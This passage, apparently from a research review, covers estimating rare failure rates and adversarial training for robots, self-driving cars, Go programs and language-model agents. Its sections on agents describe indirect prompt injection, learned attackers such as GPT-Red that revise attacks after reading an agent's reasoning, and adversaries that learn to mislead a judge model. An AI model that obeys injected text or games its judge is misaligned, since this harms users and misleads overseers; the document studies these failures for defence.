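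The second sum is an average over the tester's own choices, except that each failure counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1. After $n$ episodes drawn from $Q$, the tester can therefore estimate the failure rate as

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any $Q$ that gives at least some probability to every condition from which the policy can fail.

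For example, suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward. The robot falls from an awkward pose in 1% of episodes and never falls from any other, so the true rate is one in 100,000. In 10,000 random episodes, the tester would expect 0.1 falls. If the tester instead starts half of the episodes in awkward poses, those 5,000 episodes should produce about 50 falls. Each fall counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimate is

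$$\frac{50\times0.002}{10{,}000}=0.00001,$$

which is the right answer, with a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would need five million episodes to see 50 falls.

The choice of $Q$ determines how much the estimate varies. Since $c_i$ is either 0 or 1, the average square of each term in the estimate is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least $\big(\sum_x P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\big)^2$, with equality when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The best tester therefore oversamples dangerous conditions, but only in proportion to the square root of the failure probability $f(x)$. If a failure is 100 times as likely from one pose as from another, the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ should be only ten times as large for the first pose.

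Uesato and colleagues applied this rule with predicted failure probabilities in place of the true ones. Their estimator draws a random pose $x$, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted failure probability, and runs the policy only on the poses it keeps. It keeps a pose with a predicted failure probability of 1% one time in 10, and a pose with a probability of 0.01% one time in 100.

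To have a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true failure rate on driving, the guided estimator needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. On the humanoid, the guided estimator needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000, 34 times as many. The guided estimator also selected a more reliable version from the 50 saved humanoid versions, over three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

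### What a stable estimate can still hide

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid fall by a factor of 3,100, but it reduced the testing needed to estimate the rate of falls by a factor of only 34. Most of the difference arises because estimating the rate requires covering the range of possible failures, whereas a search can stop at the first one. A search that continues may keep finding falls from nearly identical poses, which reveal little more than a single fall does. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, criticized searches based on reinforcement learning for exploiting known failures too heavily and covering too little of the space of failures.

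An accurate estimate of the failure rate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total. If the tester rarely tries some dangerous condition, any failure there gets a large weight, so the estimate jumps when one occurs. Estimates that agree over many repetitions are therefore some evidence that the tests cover the failures that matter to the total.

The estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the robot in the example also falls once in 100,000 episodes from ordinary poses, making its true failure rate one in 50,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the tester's 5,000 ordinary episodes includes such a fall. The estimate then stays near one in 100,000, half the true rate, and the tester sees no sign of the error. In the other 5% of cases, an ordinary fall gets a weight of about 2, rather than the 0.002 given to the other falls, and the estimate jumps to about one in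 4,800. Even if the tester repeats the whole test 20 times, there is a 37% chance that this jump never occurs.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against true failure rates, which they had measured with 5 million random episodes on driving and 20 million on the humanoid. Such a check is much better evidence of coverage than stability alone, but it requires enough random episodes to measure the true rate. Checking an estimate of one failure in 100 million episodes would take hundreds of millions of them.

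The main risk is a type of failure that no weaker version of the policy showed. Early versions of a driving policy may crash on sharp bends because they steer badly, while the finished policy may drive so fast that it crashes on gentle bends after long straights. The early crashes would then provide no evidence that those tracks are dangerous, so the predictor could miss them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such cases.

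The method has some protection against errors in the predictor. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate danger, which keeps the weights from becoming too large. The humanoid predictor also raises its estimate for poses unlike any in its data. A tester can also run random testing alongside the guided test and use the random test's estimate if it finds several failures. The combination never needs more than twice as many test episodes as random testing alone. But this backup finds the failures that the predictor misses no faster than random testing does, so the $3/\epsilon$ rule still applies to them.

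### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Unlike a starting pose, which is chosen once, a driver's behavior in traffic involves new choices at every moment. If a tester changes how another driver behaves, the episode's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps. Suppose the driver would naturally swerve in 1% of steps and the tester raises this to 50%. A step with a swerve multiplies the weight by 0.02, and a step without one multiplies it by 1.98. After 20 steps without a swerve, the weight is about 860,000, so a single crash in such an episode would dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe importance sampling as severely inefficient for complex scenes, which is why many tests use only short scenes with few vehicles.

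In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published dense reinforcement learning in *Nature*, a method that trains the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method removes long, uneventful stretches of driving from the training data and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light (*Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, 2023). The researchers tested real cars on closed tracks among virtual vehicles, and the method reduced the necessary test miles by 99.99%.

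Liu and Feng give the mathematical reason for discarding uneventful data. A learning algorithm estimates the direction in which to change a network by averaging the contributions of many samples. Let $B$ be the safety-critical samples, $\tilde\mu$ the ordinary average, and $\hat\mu$ the average after setting all other contributions to zero. If the uneventful samples contribute nothing on average, both averages point in the right direction. If the size of a contribution also doesn't depend on whether the sample is critical, then

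$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{P(B)}.$$

When one sample in a million is critical, discarding the others reduces the variance at least a million-fold.

The first condition is reasonable for an adversary, which can learn little about causing crashes from an empty road. It is less plausible for the car being tested, which must also learn to drive well on empty roads. Somebody also has to define which moments are critical, and any kind of danger the definition omits disappears from the training data.

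### Crash rates for a complete driving system

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of the test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Most of the simulated vehicles behave like ordinary drivers throughout. At each step, for every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make, the test multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated probability that it would then cause a crash.

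Suppose a neighbouring car has a 0.1% chance of cutting in, which would cause a crash 20% of the time, and a 1% chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash 1% of the time. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.0002 for cutting in and 0.0001 for braking, so cutting in is the more critical manoeuvre. The test adds up these products for each vehicle and makes critical manoeuvres more frequent only for the vehicle with the highest total. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for this change. Changing one vehicle, and only at critical moments, keeps the weights from growing as they did in the swerving example.

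The estimated crash probabilities come from a model of human drivers, used in place of the car under test. This resembles Uesato and colleagues' use of weaker policies and has a similar weakness. If a self-driving car fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, nothing in the test makes that situation appear more often.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. During the test, the system also stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed.

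*TeraSim* (2025), an earlier study of the same software, estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 6,000 episodes. The study gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so it tested the planning component alone, which still crashed often.

These results are useful for Autoware's developers, but they aren't a demanding test of the method. By the $3/\epsilon$ rule, ordinary random testing would have had a 95% chance of producing a crash within about 1,000 miles. Importance sampling would help far more with a car as safe as a human driver, which would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show that it crashes less often than one.

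Autoware also failed in ordinary situations. It passed only six of a separate set of 14 predefined tests, and it hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for only extreme situations could therefore miss common failures.

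The estimated crash rate also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where the simulated distances between vehicles don't match the real ones, which makes the estimate too low. Running more episodes would make the estimate more stable without correcting this error.

Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted the drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic.

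### Finding weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Adversarial training would be much more valuable if it removed the failures that such searches find. The board game Go is an unusually clean test of whether it does. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A designer doesn't have to guess the disturbance set, because an opponent can only make legal moves, and there is no reality gap.

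*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had already trained against a capable opponent that was trying to win. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see the network's weights.

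The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search (without examining possible continuations before each move). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule preventing these passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the added rule, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72%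 of 50 games.

The adversary plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs, and it wins only by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People had used KataGo widely since 2019, but ordinary play had apparently not exposed the weakness, as Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting it.

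### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved program. The retrained adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack and won 47% of 400 games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

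In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried a more thorough defence of their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat that adversary. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. RARL alternates in a similar way, but here each side trained for much longer before the other's turn.

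The table shows the share of games an adversary won after further training against each finished program. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute with the program's.

| Program | Adversary wins at 4,096 positions per move | Adversary wins at 65,536 positions per move | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defence, 2022 | 97% | not reported | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not reported | 13% |
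| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The win rates from May 2023 to May 2024 show that another year of training on ring positions did not remove KataGo's weakness. The rates rose, but a different adversary attacked each version, so KataGo did not necessarily become easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack against the December 2023 version. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

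After nine rounds of training against adversaries, the final program, with enough search, lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to those adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary using less than 5% of the program's compute. It won 81% of games, again by capturing a ring, when the program examined 512 positions per move. Human players find the different ring attacks much alike and about equally easy to stop. The program had apparently learned to recognize particular versions of the attack rather than the general danger.

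The training did provide some protection. At 4,096 positions per move, the same new adversary won only 4% of games, and further training had stopped improving the adversary. The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play, as the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round program when both examined 4,096 positions per move. Finding enough attacks to train on was much of the difficulty, and it took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

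Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses. They trained a new program that uses a vision transformer instead, without adversarial training. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it when the program examined 512 positions per move. After further training, an adversary won 78%, even though the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The weakness therefore isn't specific to KataGo's original network design.

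These win rates are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the opponent deliberately leads the program into positions where it fails. Ordinary hazards, such as ice on a road, don't adapt to a car's weaknesses. If adversarial training removes the failures that ordinary conditions are most likely to produce, it can make a car much safer even though a determined adversary can still make it crash. For example, Uesato and colleagues' driving policies had a 20-fold lower crash rate, but the guided search still defeated them quickly. A system that faces hostile people, however, has to withstand attacks that adapt to it.

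### Adversaries have to fit the policy they test

The Go results agree with the adversary swaps on walking robots, where protagonists beat their own adversary but lost to others. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports a related problem in training humanoid robots. An adversary in a zero-sum game may stop getting better at attacking, and the robot then overfits to a weak opponent. The paper proposes rewarding the adversary specifically for causing safety failures, as well as for lowering the robot's return.

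An attacker that is strong against one policy may be weak against another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained policies with six defences and tested each one against 432 learned attackers, which all used the same method but had different training settings. The strongest 5% of settings against each defence, or about 22 attackers, overlapped little with the strongest settings against the others. A tester who tunes an attacker against one policy and reuses its settings against another may therefore make the second policy look safer than it is.

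## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a web search or an e-mail account, and returns the results as text. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning, much as they train robots. The state is the text so far, an action is a tool call or a reply, and the reward depends on whether the agent completes its task. The disturbances are also text. To randomize the environment, a developer adds typing errors, confusing tool descriptions or failed calls. In adversarial training, a second model writes text meant to make the agent do something harmful, and the software puts it in a web page, e-mail or file that the agent will read. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*.

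### Randomized tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to tool use. It takes 199 tasks with known correct tool calls from five existing benchmarks and disturbs them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 test cases. Four of these disturbances change the wording of the request or the tool descriptions. Six add a decoy tool, usually with the same name as the right one. Six more give misleading hints about which tool is cheaper or faster. The last six make the agent's first call fail, for example with a timeout, to test whether it recovers. The paper links each disturbance to a documented software fault or a published study.

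The experiments covered 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Changed wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, decoys typically by 10 to 20, failed calls by about 30 and misleading hints by about 40. Larger models did better on undisturbed tasks, but their drops in accuracy were not reliably smaller.

Zhou and colleagues based their training on ToolRL, a published method that trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 examples. They kept its code and settings but replaced either half or all of the examples with disturbed ones. The training examples were fixed text, so they could not include tool calls that fail while the agent is running.

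| | Original examples | Half disturbed | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Points lost to changed wording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Points lost to decoy tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Points lost to misleading hints | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Points lost to failed calls | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

Training only on disturbed examples closed 26% of the gap for misleading hints and 27% of the gap for failed calls, which the agent had never practised. It did not help with decoys, even though the training data included them. Each column comes from a single trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

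The randomized agent did better on failed calls because it gave up less often. The original agent failed 808 of about 1,200 such tests, 380 of them because it gave up without making another call. The randomized agent failed 702 and gave up in about 240 of those. It also made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428. The benchmark scores a wrong call and no call equally, but a wrong second attempt at a bank transfer could do far more harm than giving up.

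Agents still improved most when they trained on the kind of disturbance used in the test. When Zhou and colleagues left misleading hints out of training, accuracy on tests with such hints rose only from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when they included the hints in a training set of the same size.

AgentRobustBench measures ordinary task accuracy, not rare and severe failures. Every disturbed test contains a problem by design, and even the best model failed 47% of them. The results support Pan and colleagues' claim that randomization protects against common situations, but they can't test the part of the claim about catastrophes.

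### Human attackers and a story filter

An older experiment, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), looked for rare failures directly. The researchers had a language model continue short stories and trained a second model to filter out any continuation that injured a character. An injury that passed the filter counted as a catastrophe. They tried and failed to train a language model as the adversary, so they relied mostly on paid contractors. The contractors wrote injuries that the filter rated as safe, at first by hand and later with software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on data that included the latest examples.

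Adversarial training made failures in the filter harder to find. With the software, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the software, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

On randomly drawn story continuations, however, the failure rate did not change. The original and final filters each missed two of 2,447 injuries, or 0.08%. Finding those injuries meant labelling 100,033 passages at least twice. Two misses are still consistent with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement could have gone undetected. Much of the filter's reliability came from a strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

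Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies. Researchers using the same software could still get direct injuries past the trained filters, so the contractors' examples had covered only some of the possible failures and had missed the worst ones.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Language models have since become capable enough to act as the adversary. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a tool-using agent together in a zero-sum game, as in RARL. The agent faces the latest version of the attacker and every earlier one, much as in fictitious self-play.

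Developers now use such attackers on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker tries a text in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text before submitting it. It found kinds of attack that human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through dozens of harmful steps. OpenAI released a retrained agent but published no failure rates from before or after the retraining.

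In July 2026, the company published much more about a successor. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker earns a reward for causing a specified failure, such as leaking private data. The defending models earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender that refuses to do anything gains nothing. When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many defenders taught it to look for each one's weakness.

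In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained defenders against a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test and refine its attacks, and an attacker that kept learning. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is some of the most direct evidence from language models that a learned adversary is better than a fixed source of disturbances, although the fixed sources in this experiment were also adversarial rather than random.

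OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also reports that on the company's hardest test of instructions typed directly into a chat, GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability. The models differ in many other ways, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement.

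GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That is a low rate for accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The model was also less reliable outside its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests with strong indirect attacks and kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had withheld from training.

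GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks. In several tests, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but Wallace and colleagues do not report retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. In the Go experiments, retraining the attacker against the finished defender made the attacks succeed again.

### Varied tasks and learned attacks compared

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested task variety and an adversary separately. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, fills in web forms in a simulator. The simulator is also a language model, and it predicts the next page after each action. In the first stage, another model invents new tasks and gets the highest reward for those the agent completes about half of the time. This resembles the methods that steer randomization toward hard environments. In the second stage, an adversary adds one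 misleading notice per task. It is rewarded only if the agent succeeds without the notice and fails with it, so, like an adversary trained to maximize regret, it gains nothing from tasks the agent can't do anyway.

The table shows the percentage of 150 test tasks that the agent completed, according to a judge model.

| Training | No attack | Learned attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 48.1 |
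| New tasks only | 79.3 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial stage only | 76.7 | 57.0 |
| Both | 81.3 | 57.5 |

New tasks alone produced about two-thirds of the full improvement under attack, apparently because a more competent agent is harder to distract. The adversarial stage alone produced nearly all of that improvement but helped less when there was no attack. The gap between 54.3% and 57.0% is small, and each row again comes from only one trained agent.

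The attackers in the table also supplied the attacks used in training, so good results against them are to be expected, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out about its own defender. Hashmi and colleagues therefore also tested the agent against Kimi-K3, a stronger model that was not used in training. Task completion under its attacks rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, so the benefit carried over to a new attacker, but the agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks.

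### Open-ended text and fallible judges

A designer can limit a simulated push to 2 newtons, but text has no comparable measure of strength, since changing one word can reverse an instruction. Developers instead restrict where the adversary may write and what it may submit. GPT-Red can usually change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. It is much harder than in physics to know whether the disturbance set includes the real danger, because nobody can list everything a stranger might write. GPT-Red has also been trained less on images and on attacks spread over a long conversation.

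Text can also change which action is right. A notice that a form has moved could be an attack or useful information, whereas a slippery floor doesn't change a robot's goal. If the adversary makes the task impossible, the agent's failure is weak evidence about its robustness. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks were still possible after an attack, so their completion rates may understate what the agent could do.

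Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult. A physics simulator can measure whether a humanoid's head is too close to the ground. Zhou and colleagues could score tool calls with fixed rules, and Ziegler and colleagues paid people to label injuries, but many newer experiments rely on another language model to judge failures. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), for example, uses a single model's judgements of both the safety and the usefulness of the agent's behaviour as the training reward.

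An adversary trained this way may learn to mislead the judge instead of the agent. This is a real risk in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, because the judge reads the same untrusted pages as the agent. Their results also suggest that a judge can be lenient. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of tasks according to the judge in the simulator, but only 25.6% according to a strict check of the submitted form in a real browser. Part of that difference may be due to the browser rather than the judge.

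Judging errors matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, and the judge wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000. A million episodes would then contain about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Wallace and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale when they tested GPT-5.6 on a set of attacks written by people. The only attack recorded as successful was a grading mistake.

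### Forecasting rare outputs

Language models have an advantage over robots in this kind of testing because they calculate a probability for every possible next token. A tester can therefore work out the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it, whereas a trial with a robot shows only whether the robot fell.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures in large deployments from small tests. For each request, they measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful response, and converted it to a score:

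$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score among $n$ requests often grows linearly with $\log n$. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger $n$.

For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a $p$ of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a $p$ of 0.1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor, here 0.75. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and about 2% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

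The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can shift it considerably.

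Another approach tries to estimate the probability of an output without finding any request that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that importance sampling needs such requests, which makes it at least as hard as the search an adversary performs. The paper instead proposes recording the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splitting each recording into two parts. The method then combines parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations, and counts how many would lead to the rare output. The estimate can be biased if the two parts depend on each other, a problem that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Both papers study outputs of a single word or word fragment, which are much simpler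 than a harmful sequence of tool calls.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory and reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests. The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with 30% of these for fitting and 70% for checking. If the split was random, nearly every request in the checking set had a paraphrase in the fitting set, which would make the forecast easier than it would be for new requests.

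Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That assumption may be reasonable for millions of ordinary users over a short period. It fails when somebody discovers and shares a new attack, because requests that were one in a million during testing can then quickly become common.

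## Trials on physical robots and records from road vehicles

Robots, like language models, can face different conditions in use than in testing. Trials on real robots leave little doubt that domain randomization is useful, and sometimes essential, but they also show that policies trained with it can still fail often in conditions their designers did not foresee.

### A bicycle that could ride only in simulation

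Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a policy to ride a two-wheeled robot down mountain-bike trails. The robot steers with its front fork, drives its rear wheel and balances with the help of two joints in its upper body. They trained the policy in simulation on 1,000 randomly generated stretches of trail. They also varied friction from 0.5 to 1.2 and the robot's mass by up to 10%, pushed the robot at random, added noise to its sensor readings and mislabelled parts of its map.

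To measure what this variation contributed, Jenelten and colleagues trained another policy on the same kind of trails with the random physics and the noise switched off. They tested both policies in a simulator without random disturbances. The policy trained without randomization survived 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the difficulty of the trail, while the randomized policy survived 78% to 94%. But on the real robot, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and fell immediately.

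A designer who relied on the simulated results would have chosen the policy that could not ride. The simulated figures come from one training run per policy, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The experiment also removed the random physics and the sensor noise together, and either one might have prevented the vibrations.

### Seventy-nine runs on a real trail

When the randomized policy rode a trail in Zurich, 77 of 79 runs ended in a fall. Excluding one day that the team cut short, the median run covered about 74 metres and the longest covered 242. In simulation, the final version of the policy completed 91% of the hardest trails, each about 36 metres long. At that rate, if falls were equally likely on every stretch, half of the runs would get past 260 metres. The real trail differed from the simulated ones, so comparing the two medians gives only a rough measure of the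 reality gap.

Jenelten and colleagues sorted the 67 falls from the three full days by their main cause.

| Main cause | Falls |
|---|---|
| The robot left the trail | 23 |
| A wheel slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| The robot hit a narrow obstacle, such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
| The terrain map was wrong, usually because of vegetation | 10 |

Slipping caused 20 falls even though training had varied friction widely, possibly because loose stones move under a tyre and a solid simulated surface with low friction does not reproduce that movement. The narrow obstacles were too small to appear in the policy's terrain map, so the policy could not steer around them however long it trained. Tall grass appeared in the map as a solid wall. The training noise included wrong labels and small height errors, but not false walls.

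On the shortened day, the robot faced a change that nobody had included in training. New leaves and flowers had altered the look of the trail since the previous visit, and the share of the robot's path that its vision system marked as impassable rose from 3% to 12%. The median run fell to 25 metres on the lower part of the trail and 6 metres on the upper part. The team recorded new footage, retrained the vision system and changed how it filled gaps in the map. Like F4R and Fail2Progress, this remedy started from failures that had already happened.

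An indoor obstacle course gives a cleaner comparison between simulation and reality, because the robot received an accurate map and its position from external cameras. The policy had to steer around poles, jump a gap of 1.2 metres, land on a staircase and stop upright. It succeeded in 99% of simulated attempts but 8 of 10 real ones, and both failures were falls just after landing. If the real failure rate were also 1%, two or more failures in ten attempts would have about a 0.4% chance, so even this small trial is good evidence of a reality gap.

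Earlier versions had also learned to cross the gap too slowly, so the rear wheel struck the edge of the stairs. This worked in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. More randomized practice would not have discouraged the manoeuvre, because the simulator did not model the damage. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomization and the track to avoid this and other problems, so the 8 successes also reflect repeated corrections based on real failures.

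### A penalty for disagreement among simulators

In SPiDR, As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost wherever randomized simulators disagree about the next state. With $n$ such simulators, the ordinary safety cost $c$ at each step of training becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state that simulator $i$ predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four of eight simulators predict that a robot will move at 1.0 m/s and the other four predict 1.4 m/s, while they agree about everything else. The variance is 0.04, so a $\lambda$ of 10 adds 0.4 to the cost of that step. In the simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep policies within their limits, and they added little to the training time.

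As and colleagues tested the method on a small remote-controlled car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Each policy had five trials on the car, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and ten on the Go1, which had to follow speed commands. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Extreme joint angles can make the legs strike each other, which may cause a fall or damage the robot.

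On both robots, policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both settings. The same pattern appeared on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm. The published result is an average cost over trials, so it does not show what share of trials exceeded the limit.

The extra caution sacrificed little reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more than plain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. However, SPiDR requires someone to choose $\lambda$. As and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, testing the policy on the real robot, and lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost approaches the limit. A large enough starting value can make the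 first real trial safe, but later improvements depend on real data.

In a separate simulated test, As and colleagues trained a car in a simple simulator and tested it in one with tyre forces and a more detailed motor. They widened the randomization range of one throttle setting in steps, from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.9, but the car still broke its safety limit. Varying the throttle does not produce the missing tyre forces. SPiDR met the limit in that environment by avoiding uncertain situations, not by learning how tyres behave.

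### Loads and surfaces outside the range

Two studies from November 2026 tested legged robots in conditions that their training had excluded. Dai and colleagues used a 19 kg two-legged robot whose small pointed feet make it hard to balance. Its original policy had trained with added loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients of at least 0.4. The researchers loaded the robot with 15 kg or put it on a plastic sheet covered in oil. The original policy failed all five trials under each condition.

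To fix this, they collected about 30 minutes of real movement in each new condition, using 20 policies saved during training. They used these data to correct a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then continued training the policy inside that network. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. The improvement is too large to dismiss as luck, but five successes in five trials are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

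In simulation, Dai and colleagues also tried a range wide enough to include both conditions. The table gives the percentage of ten-second segments that each policy completed without failing, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3 | 54 |
| Wide range | 0 | 0 |
| Wide range, with a policy that infers the conditions from recent movement | 70 | 95 |
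| Simulator fitted to the recorded data | 96 | 0 |
| Learned model of the new conditions | 97 | 99 |

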